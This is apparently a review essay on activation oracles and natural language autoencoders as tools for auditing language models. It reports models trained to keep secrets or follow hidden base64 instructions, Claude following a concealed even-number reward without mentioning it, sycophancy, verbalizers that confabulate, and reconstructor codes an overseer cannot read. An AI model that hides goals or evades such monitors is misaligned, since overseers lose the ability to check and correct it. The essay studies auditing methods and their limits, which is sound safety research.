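Karvonen and colleagues obtained more encouraging results when they used their activation oracles on fine-tuned models whose secrets the oracles had never learned.

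The oracle scored 21% on the 20 Taboo models, one of three kinds of secret-keeping model that Cywiński and colleagues had created. The best earlier method that reads internals scored 4%. The secrets in Taboo are ordinary words like "moon", so the oracle doesn't have to spell anything new, as it would for PersonaQA-Fantasy. But it has no advance information about which model hides which word, and a guess from all the common nouns in English would almost never be right. The oracle's own knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for its success.

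A second set of models learned to give answers suited to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. In the third test, Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow a hidden instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

The hidden-instruction result is weaker evidence that descriptions reveal anything the transcript does not. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but they also say the instruction was encoded in base64, a standard, reversible way of writing data as text. An overseer who recognized the encoding could decode the instruction without looking at any activations.

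Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could tell what fine-tuning had changed. They trained six models to give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous behaviour in extreme sports, or give bad medical advice. Each model and its original version then read the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, which contained no clue about the fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the oracle the difference. Because both models had read the same words, the difference mainly reflected the fine-tuning.

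An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received ten of the oracle's answers and could also question both models. Its conclusions scored 2 out of 5 on average, meaning it identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as finance, but did not detect that anything was wrong with the advice. An earlier method for reading activation differences scored about the same, and agents without access to the models' internals scored slightly lower. A higher score may not have been possible, because half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models showed much misalignment outside its own subject.

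### Why the PersonaQA results differ

The original PersonaQA was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These figures are higher than those in the original study, but the tests differ in several ways:

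| | Original, shuffled | Original, fantasy | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 72 | 100 |
| Answers | Real countries, foods and games | Invented words | Real countries, foods and games |
| Target model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Verbalizer's training | LatentQA | LatentQA | LatentQA, classification and context prediction |
| Accuracy | 0% to 8%, depending on the attribute | 0% | About 14% for open models, 35% for Haiku |

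The rebuilt version uses shuffled facts and ordinary words, so it should be compared with PersonaQA-Shuffled. It doesn't show whether an oracle could score above zero on the fantasy version. The improvement over the shuffled results could come from the broader training, but also from the different target models or how the researchers taught them the facts. For Haiku, the choice of training data made no clear difference.

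It is also unclear how good 14% is. A linear probe would give a rough idea of how much information the activations contain, but training one requires many people who share each answer, and the rebuilt dataset often has only three to five. Karvonen and colleagues point to the 25% that probes reached in the earlier study. Their oracles reached more than half of that, but the 25% comes from a different dataset and model, and a probe trained on 160 people doesn't set an upper limit on what can be extracted. The target models' own knowledge was also fragile, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

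The 5% baseline may also make the oracles look better than they are. An untrained verbalizer performs badly partly because it handles the format poorly, while an oracle has learned to give short, plausible answers. The control experiment in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* showed how much this kind of training can improve a reader's performance on classification questions even when it receives no activations. A better baseline would be the same trained oracle reading the activations for a different person.

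These results suggest that a verbalizer can sometimes read facts stored only in the target model's weights, but not reliably. The secret words are the most convincing result because they are hard to guess, though the oracle was wrong about them nearly four times out of five.

### Asking the model instead

A fact can be missing from a transcript and still be easy to get from the model. Overseers can often send the target model more prompts, which counts as ordinary access under the definition of privileged information. The facts in PersonaQA-Fantasy therefore aren't privileged, since the researchers confirmed that the target model knew them by prompting it. The dataset is useful for testing whether a verbalizer can read activations, but an overseer could learn the same facts, such as Gravos Brixuna's country, by asking the target model.

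Prompting also worked on the models that had learned to keep secrets. The best method without access to internals was to make the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is...". The activation oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret and did worse on the third. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could also detect hallucinations from a single activation, but simple prompting did well at this too in an informal experiment. According to Denamganaï, prompting-based tools beat those that read internals, including activation oracles, on AuditBench, an auditing benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

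The case for reading a model's internals is stronger when the model deliberately conceals something. Prompting depends on what the target model can and will output, and a more capable model might not reveal its secret after a few suggestive words. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this makes auditing tests relevant to safety, but acknowledge that the tests may not represent many problems in actual deployment.

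Most of these secrets are also stable facts stored in a model's weights, so overseers can try one prompt after another until something works. But a suspicion can arise during a single run. If the overseer asks Claude afterwards whether it took the Kyle scenario for a test, the question itself suggests the idea, and the answer may not match what the activations represented at the time. Descriptions could be more useful than prompting in such cases, but researchers also have the fewest known answers to check them against there.

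### What a fair test requires

A fair test would use information that the target model has, the transcript doesn't settle and the verbalizer doesn't already know. It would also compare the verbalizer with a model that reads the same context as text. That model should have equivalent training, or else the verbalizer may win simply because it has practised the task. The existing tests meet these conditions to different degrees:

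| Test | Does the transcript leave the answer open? | Does the verbalizer lack the information? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fact questions | No, for a reader with general knowledge | No | Text-only model, which did as well or better |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Yes | Yes | Text-only model, which also scored zero |
| Rebuilt PersonaQA | Yes | Yes | Untrained verbalizer, which did worse |
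| Taboo | Yes | Yes | Other methods for reading internals, and prompting |
| Hidden instruction | No, if the reader can decode base64 | Yes | Other methods for reading internals, and prompting |

The scoring also has to be fair, because a poor choice of score can hide a real signal. Bauer and colleagues used an oracle to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No" when sycophancy was present. In a randomly chosen pair of cases, one with sycophancy and one without, this relative probability would be higher for the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

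Bauer and colleagues designed AObench to be hard to pass by text inversion. One of its tests takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that recovers only those tokens will fail, but one that also recovers the earlier context from the activations can pass. An overseer with the full transcript already has that context. Passing is therefore good evidence that the oracle uses the activations, but not that its answers add anything to the transcript.

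The task of predicting whether a model was going to revise its reasoning allows a more direct comparison, because the researchers also gave Qwen3-8B the full text and asked it the same question. The original oracle did about as well as Qwen when it read activations from 20 tokens, and better when it read 50. But its score was low even with 50 tokens, and unlike Qwen, it had special training.

Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues also tried a stricter control, a model trained on the same questions and answers as the oracle but given the text leading up to each activation instead of the activation. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once and don't consider it strong evidence, but the result is plausible because the text-trained model is a copy of the target model and can compute much the same activations when it reads the same text. If the result held on every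 task, they write, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring, though they would still be useful for studying what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model.

This limits the value of descriptions most when the target is an ordinary model and the overseer has a copy of it. An oracle is more likely to reveal something new about a fine-tuned model, because a copy of the original can't recompute what the fine-tuning added. But an overseer who can read a fine-tuned model's activations may well have its weights too, and could train a copy of that model to answer questions from text. The evaluation would then need the same control, using that copy.

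The same question applies to monitors that output a score instead of a description. Denamganaï discusses work by Parrack and colleagues, who judge a deception probe by how much its scores improve a monitor that already reads the transcript. They found only a small improvement, and the probe made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the visible text settled whether the model was being truthful. A similar test of descriptions would compare an overseer who reads only the transcript with another who judges the same cases using both the transcript and the descriptions.

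Researchers may also credit the internals with something that better questioning would have found. Denamganaï describes a benchmark, Pando, that addresses this by training some models to explain themselves faithfully, some to give no explanation, and others to give a misleading rule. A tool for reading internals should be most useful with the last two groups, because overseers can ask the first.

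Denamganaï proposes a test that keeps a transcript fixed and alters the model's activations as it reads, pushing them towards one persona or another. Someone who read only the transcript could do no better than chance at identifying the persona, so any success above that would have to come from the activations. He hasn't run this experiment. Researchers would first have to confirm by some other means that the change had produced the intended state, and the altered activations may be unlike anything the verbalizer learned to read.

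## How often do the descriptions state things that are false?

Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 once described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's royal annals. The title would fit well in such a text, but the text doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call errors like this confabulations. An overseer can catch this one by searching the text, but then has to decide how far to trust the description's other claims, including those that a search can't check.

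### How researchers measure the error rate

To estimate how common such errors are, researchers have a second model split each description into separate claims and check each claim against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which also sorted the claims by how specific they were. They found that it was generally reliable but misclassified some claims.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the judge and gave it more explicit rules. A claim is supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and otherwise unsupported. The judge must quote the words that support or contradict a claim, but it needs no evidence to call one unsupported. Overlooking a relevant sentence will therefore make the error rate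 look too high.

This method works only for claims about the input. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation and predictions about upcoming text. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tell their judge to skip any claim whose truth it can't determine. Their error rates therefore leave out the claims that an overseer most needs to check.

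A claim can also be wrong about the text but right about the activation, as the early references to Russian apparently were. Similarly, a model reading about Korean court records might represent the title of the most famous ones, even if the text doesn't mention it. So the error rate for claims about the text could be higher or lower than the error rate for claims about the model's state.

### Themes are more reliable than details

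Zhang and Turner give the rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA:

| Kind of claim | Example | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims, including the title of the annals, were at least related to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sensibly read descriptions for their themes and put little weight on single details. But more than a third of the claims about themes were also wrong, and errors that fit the topic are harder to notice than absurd ones.

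Repetition is another cue to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and checked whether claims made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. True claims recurred more often than false ones, as we would expect if neighbouring activations contain some of the same information about the text while the verbalizer's false details vary from token to token.

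How much recurrence helps identify true claims depends on how often false claims also recur. Suppose that 30 out of 100 claims are true, and that half of the true claims recur but only a fifth of the false ones do. An overseer who keeps only recurring claims will have 15 true ones and 14 false ones, so about half are true, up from 30%. Recurrence also fails as a cue if the verbalizer habitually makes the same mistake, and it makes accurate claims look doubtful when they describe something the target model represents for only a token or two.

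### Training doesn't reduce the errors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. They had some reason to expect the rate to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do.

Lek and colleagues got a worse result when they reran the recipe on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B). They measured assertion risk, the proportion of claims that were unsupported or contradicted. It tended to rise as reconstruction improved, and so did the share of the text that those claims took up. The increases after the warm start reached 11 percentage points. Assertion risk was also high in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, ranging from 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B.

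Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a confabulation index. Half of the index measures assertion risk and half measures writing defects, so some of the correlation comes from bad writing. Two quantities that both rise during training will also correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must come with more false claims.

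One example shows how a description can be wrong and still informative. The source text is a single sentence explaining that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, but the names it gives are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames look like garbled versions of the right one.

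To measure this kind of usefulness, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge had to say who lent the book in one text, using only a description of that text (the right description) or of the other text (the wrong one). The researchers divided the probability the judge gave to the correct answer with the right description by the probability with the wrong one. The logarithm of this ratio rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 at the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4. A value of 1 means the correct answer was about 2.7 times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. Most of the rise came from the wrong description becoming more misleading. The benefit of the right description over no description grew much less, from at most 0.29 to at most 0.49. The descriptions had become more specific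 to their texts, although more of their claims were false.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and also found a decline. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave partial credit for claims that were partly true.

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Zhang and Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Three Claude models | Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B |
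| Author of the warm-start texts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude |
| Maximum length of a description | About 500 tokens | 150 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Change after the warm start | False claims roughly flat | Unsupported claims rose | True claims fell from 21% to 7.6% |

The size of the target model may explain the difference. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Opus 4.6 is presumably far larger than any of the open models in these reruns. Among the released NLAs, the two for larger models had lower error rates than the two for smaller ones. The shorter descriptions could matter too. The choice of model to write the warm-start texts probably isn't the explanation, because Zhang and Turner used Claude and still saw accuracy fall. Nobody has used the same judge to evaluate all of these training runs.

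The choice of text may also affect the measured rates. Lek and colleagues trained on web documents of at least 128 tokens but measured assertion risk on texts from classification datasets. At least some of those texts are very short, like the sentence about Jonn Hart. A single sentence can support few claims, so a description of the usual length will probably contain many unsupported ones.

Another possibility is that the descriptions became more specific while each kind of claim stayed equally reliable. At the rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, if half of a description's claims were themes and half were details, 44% of them would be right. If only a quarter were themes, 34% would be right, even though the verbalizer had become no worse at either kind. This would be consistent with descriptions becoming both more distinctive and less accurate, but Lek and colleagues don't sort their claims by specificity,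 so their results can't confirm it.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues argue that the standard reward misses some of the information in a description, because the reconstructor has to commit to a single vector. When activations and estimates all have length 1, the smallest average error that it can achieve for a description $z$ is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

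where $u$ is the estimate and $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that could have led to $z$. Only that average affects the best possible reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it down to "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best possible error is 2 either way. The verbalizer gains nothing by including this true information.

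Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. After standardizing the activation's coordinates, the software mixes the result, $x$, with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t x + b_t \varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

Suppose that the true direction is east and that the noisy copy lies about halfway between east and north. Without a description, the reconstructor has to hedge between the two. With "east or west", it can rule out north and recover the right answer. The verbalizer's reward is based on how well the reconstructor estimates the noise, $\hat\varepsilon$, added up over a range of noise levels:

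$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon \rVert^2 \, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a_t^2}{b_t^2}$$

At $\lambda = -8$ the copy is almost pure noise, and at $\lambda = 8$ it is almost pure signal. Most of the useful feedback comes from the levels in between, where the reconstructor can partly infer the activation from the copy but still needs the description. In the compass example, "east or west" raises the average reward by about $\log 2$, or one bit, because it halves the possibilities.

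Flow-NLA had a lower assertion risk on all three models:

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard recipe, rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions had a third to a half fewer writing defects than the reruns. A judge could classify the source texts about as accurately from either kind of description. The judge was slightly worse with Flow-NLA at predicting whether Qwen or Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better at predicting this for Gemma.

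This is an improvement, but most of the claims are still unsupported. Late in training, assertion risk was near or below its level at the warm start, so Flow-NLA mainly stopped the errors from growing. It's not clear why it worked. The compass argument explains how the new reward can capture more information, but it doesn't explain why the text should be truer, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. They also changed other parts of the training, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, and they caution against attributing the whole difference to the new objective.

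### Oracles answer with too much confidence

Activation oracles write less text than NLAs, but an overseer has even less to go on when judging an answer. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of training data, none of which teaches an oracle to answer that it can't tell. An oracle that lacks the information will therefore usually guess. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were often confident in the wrong secret word.

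The wording of the question also matters. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, scores shifted by up to 10% in either direction. One pair of questions in those tests was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, and an oracle could agree with it without using the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each of their secret-keeping tests, used a separate set of prompts to pick the better one, and reported its score. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but an overseer who doesn't know any of the answers can't choose a wording this way. The effect of wording also makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. Their oracle's seven-point lead on the hidden-instruction test is smaller than the shift Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got from rewording,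 though the two studies used different oracles and tasks.

An oracle's output can also include a made-up reason that fits the question. The irrelevant answer about electronic locks included the claim that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is "sticky" in their minds. An overseer who asked why the assistant gave its answer could easily accept this as the assistant's motive.

### Where the false claims come from

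There are several plausible causes, and they predict different things:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The verbalizer's own knowledge | False claims are typical of the topic |
| The warm-start texts | Errors and habits in those texts persist in the descriptions |
| Inference beyond the activation | Descriptions contain sensible conclusions that the target model never reached |
| A reward that ignores truth | False claims survive if they don't hurt reconstruction, and training can remove them at little cost |

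The wrong title for the Korean annals is the kind of error that the verbalizer's own knowledge would produce. So is the error described earlier, where verbalizers gave the nationality that a person's name suggests instead of the one the target model had learned. But this knowledge may only determine which false claim appears. If an activation encodes the topic but not the name, a verbalizer that has to write a name can only guess.

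To test the influence of the warm-start texts, Zhang and Turner first added the same sentence to every text: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. They then had Claude express a love of Carthage in its analyses. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Descriptions have limited space, and a sentiment that doesn't vary with the activation takes up space that could hold information useful to the reconstructor.

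False statements about the text were much more persistent. When Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement false, the NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, though only 0.7% of its claims were true at the end of training. Zhang and Turner suggest that the false statements may vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn to decode. The few true parts may also be enough for the reconstructor, since Claude usually quoted the final words correctly even when told to make things up. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each normal analysis, which describes the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67.

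The warm start may also cause errors even when its texts are accurate, by teaching the verbalizer to state details that the activation doesn't contain. This would help explain why only 21% of claims were true in Zhang and Turner's normal NLA before reinforcement learning began, but it can't explain the later fall to 7.6%.

There is much less evidence about inference beyond the activation, because the error rates don't measure how often it happens. If a verbalizer states a correct conclusion that the target model never reached, the judge will count it as a true claim.

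There is better evidence that the reward contributes to false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation, because their error rate stayed flat. But the error rate rose in the open models, which weakens that argument, at least for those models. Descriptions also seem to have plenty of room for claims that make little difference to the reward. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* (2026) reports that a small length penalty made the descriptions from Qwen3-8B NLAs about 40% shorter, with a fairly small loss of FVE.

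Some false claims may help the reconstructor. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), an informal forum post about a single model, Qwen 3.6-27B, reports that about 90% of the specific claims in its descriptions had no support in the text. Yet replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. A wrong name can apparently still contain information about the correct one, as "Gellell" might about "Grizzell".

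The post's author then added a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. This would be expected if the original reward had favored neither true nor false names. However, the added reward checks only for exact matches, so a verbalizer can also earn it by putting a name from the source text into a false claim.

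## Can any test separate a true description from a false one?

An overseer can't compare a description with the activation, but software can, by rebuilding the activation from the text. False names can help the reconstructor, which suggests that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction could never show this by itself.

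A description can have one part that identifies an activation and another that characterizes what it does. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. Someone could then delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Either edit would change the score only to the extent that it shifted the reconstructed vector, whether or not the new claim was true.

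Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' analysis suggested that the model represented Texas before it answered "Austin". This explanation predicts that replacing the Texas representation with one for California would change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. The prediction could have failed if the explanation had been wrong. A reconstruction score provides no such prediction. In an idealized case, "the Lone Star State" would score as high as "the state where Dallas is", although only the second phrase helps to explain the answer.

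This argument limits what a good score can guarantee. True descriptions might still score better than false ones most of the time, which would make the score useful in practice.

### Comparing descriptions that differ in one claim

Denamganaï tested this in a draft from October 2026. He had Qwen2.5-7B read 40 real conversations between users and a chatbot, took one activation from each, and had a released NLA describe it. He then compared each description with altered or unrelated ones. To score a candidate description $c$, the software passes it through the reconstructor and measures how closely the result points in the same direction as the real activation $h$:

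$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(\hat h(c),\, h)$$

He first compared each description with descriptions of eight other conversations. The right one scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

For a harder test, another language model rewrote the original to change one claim and little else. One rewrite changed the user's interest in "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance. A judge model removed rewrites that kept the same meaning, such as those that replaced "benefits" with "advantages", which left only 48% of the one-claim rewrites. The original beat the remaining rewrites 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Changing two or four claims instead of one made no clear difference.

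| Competing description | How often the original scored higher | Average error added to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Another conversation's description | 100% | 23.86° |
| The original with one claim falsified | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| The original with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% | 0.05° |

The last column explains the poor result. The reconstruction from the original description already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. Pythagoras' theorem gives a reasonable estimate of the new error:

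$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The reconstruction moves mostly sideways, so it ends up hardly any farther from the activation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees farther away on average, about 30 times as much as a false claim did. A true description that has been reworded can therefore score worse than a false one that keeps nearly all of the original wording.

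The score is slightly sensitive to truth. Rival descriptions with a false claim lost slightly more often than descriptions with a mechanically swapped word, although Denamganaï had predicted the opposite. The difference is small and statistically fragile.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original descriptions were true. This is doubtful, since Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of the claims from what appears to be the same NLA were unsupported or contradicted by the text. If the original claim was already false, neither version is right, and the original should win about half the time. Suppose that only a quarter of the altered claims had been true to begin with. The score would then have to favour the true version about 91% of the time to produce the overall result:

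$$0.25 \times 0.91 + 0.75 \times 0.5 \approx 0.602$$

The actual proportion is unknown. The score may hardly depend on whether a description is true, or many of the comparisons may not have included a true version.

Denamganaï treats the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human overseer, because it trained alongside the verbalizer and the software compares its output with the real activation. But a person who had read "trademark" in a description would choose the version that contained "trademark". The person's problem is that the description may have been wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about the reconstruction score than about people.

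The experiment also tested only one NLA, and only on claims about the conversation, which an overseer could check in the transcript. The reconstructor might do better or worse with claims about plans and intentions. Denamganaï suggests adding a term to the training objective that rewards the NLA for distinguishing true descriptions from similar false ones. This would require descriptions that researchers know to be true, which are easiest to get for claims about the text.

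A reconstruction score that rises during training doesn't show that the descriptions are true either. According to Denamganaï, a study by Anurin found that reinforcement learning raised the FVE while the descriptions' success at revealing implanted behaviours declined or fluctuated. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt. Such a summary would be enough to tell 40 conversations apart, so it could produce the perfect result in the first comparison without revealing anything about the model's reasoning.

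### Deleting or changing a single claim

If a claim is true of the activation, removing it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and measured the increase in error. Deleting true claims raised the error most on average. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones.

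These differences were noisy in individual transcripts, and the team calls the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. An overseer can't rely on an average over many sentences to judge whether a particular sentence is true.

Šekrst and Geld also point out that closeness to the right topic would produce the same order. A false claim about Korean court records would usually give a vector nearer the right one than a false claim about cooking would, and true claims are nearest on average. Every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment doesn't show how the reconstructor treats claims about what the model is thinking.

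In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The study tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a reconstruction score where 0 is no better than a mismatched activation and 1 is perfect. The descriptions averaged 0.84. When Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one by one, only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and only 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

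This method needs careful editing. Dingeto tried two models as editors. Almost a third of one model's edits were invalid, mostly because they rewrote too much of the surrounding text, and this made the reconstruction appear about seven times more dependent on single claims. The 2.1% comes from the more precise editor, but it is probably too low, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

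Both studies of Qwen2.5-7B suggest that most of a description's specific claims make very little difference to its reconstruction score. Dingeto found that masking the words that carry content reduced the score to 4% of its original value, while a paraphrase kept 89%. So the reconstruction does depend on the description's general meaning.

One reason may be that the details aren't in the activation. Linear probes that Dingeto trained on single activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. If the verbalizer has to supply details that the activation doesn't contain, changing those details shouldn't hurt the reconstruction much.

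Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. Both raised the reward without improving the claim-by-claim results. The verbalizer had apparently learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that changed what the reward counted.

### Looking for hidden codes

A description could also reconstruct well because the verbalizer and reconstructor have developed a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes should destroy any information hidden in the wording or the order of the points, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training.

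Denamganaï got a similar result with paraphrases from a model that had not been trained with the NLA, though the two share a base model. He measured how far each rewrite moved the reconstruction, relative to the distance to another conversation's description. The median paraphrase moved it by 2.1% of that distance. Shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%, but word order also matters in ordinary English, so this is weak evidence of a code. About one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

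Passing these tests is evidence against a code based on style or phrasing. But a paraphrase keeps the claims, so it would also keep a code made of false claims.

Dingeto found such codes in a small experiment where the truth was known. The target models learned from artificial stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the first three details but before the last two. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer's description placed her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction score was still 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the score by about 0.1, while replacing the true name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned to use false words as signals.

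All five standard training runs produced codes like this. An overseer would read "market" as a claim about the story, but the reconstructor had learned to associate the word with some other property of the activation. Rewording the sentence wouldn't expose the code if the new version still contained "market".

To detect these codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on that verbalizer's descriptions. With the original reconstructor, the reconstruction depended on between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded positions. With the independent one, this fell to between 8% and 23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, true claims should have lost their effect too. An independent reconstructor trained on differently worded sentences gave much the same result.

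This test could help explain how the NLA that Zhang and Turner trained to make false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. If an independent reconstructor did much worse with that NLA's descriptions, the false statements would probably be acting as a code.

The released NLAs don't seem to depend mainly on such conventions. In Anurin's study, as Denamganaï reports it, one model's reconstructor could still use descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The switch lowered FVE by about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may depend on the particular pair of verbalizer and reconstructor, but differences between the two target models could also explain some of the loss.

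An independent reconstructor can only show that reconstructors other than the one paired with the verbalizer can use the information in a description. Two reconstructors could interpret "Gellell" as a hint that the text contains a name like "Grizzell", and the description would still be false.

### Steering the model with an edited description

Intervening on the model comes closer to testing whether a description of it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that Claude had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line.

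To test this, the team edited a description to fit a different rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction:

$$\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$$

They then ran Claude again and added this direction to its real activation at the line break:

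$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was high enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time. Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The team suggests that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

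Adding a direction derived from text about mice might make Claude more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude was supposed to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team edited five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, replacing references to a reward with references to a penalty. They averaged the resulting directions and added the average at that token.

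The edit only reversed the value of even numbers, and Claude became much more likely to give an odd number. A random direction of the same kind had less effect, and Claude still gave a number every time, so general disruption doesn't explain the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions had captured what Claude believed about the reward before it chose a number.

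Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have responded much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. This would show that the altered state affects Claude's choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. All three could respond to the change in the same way.

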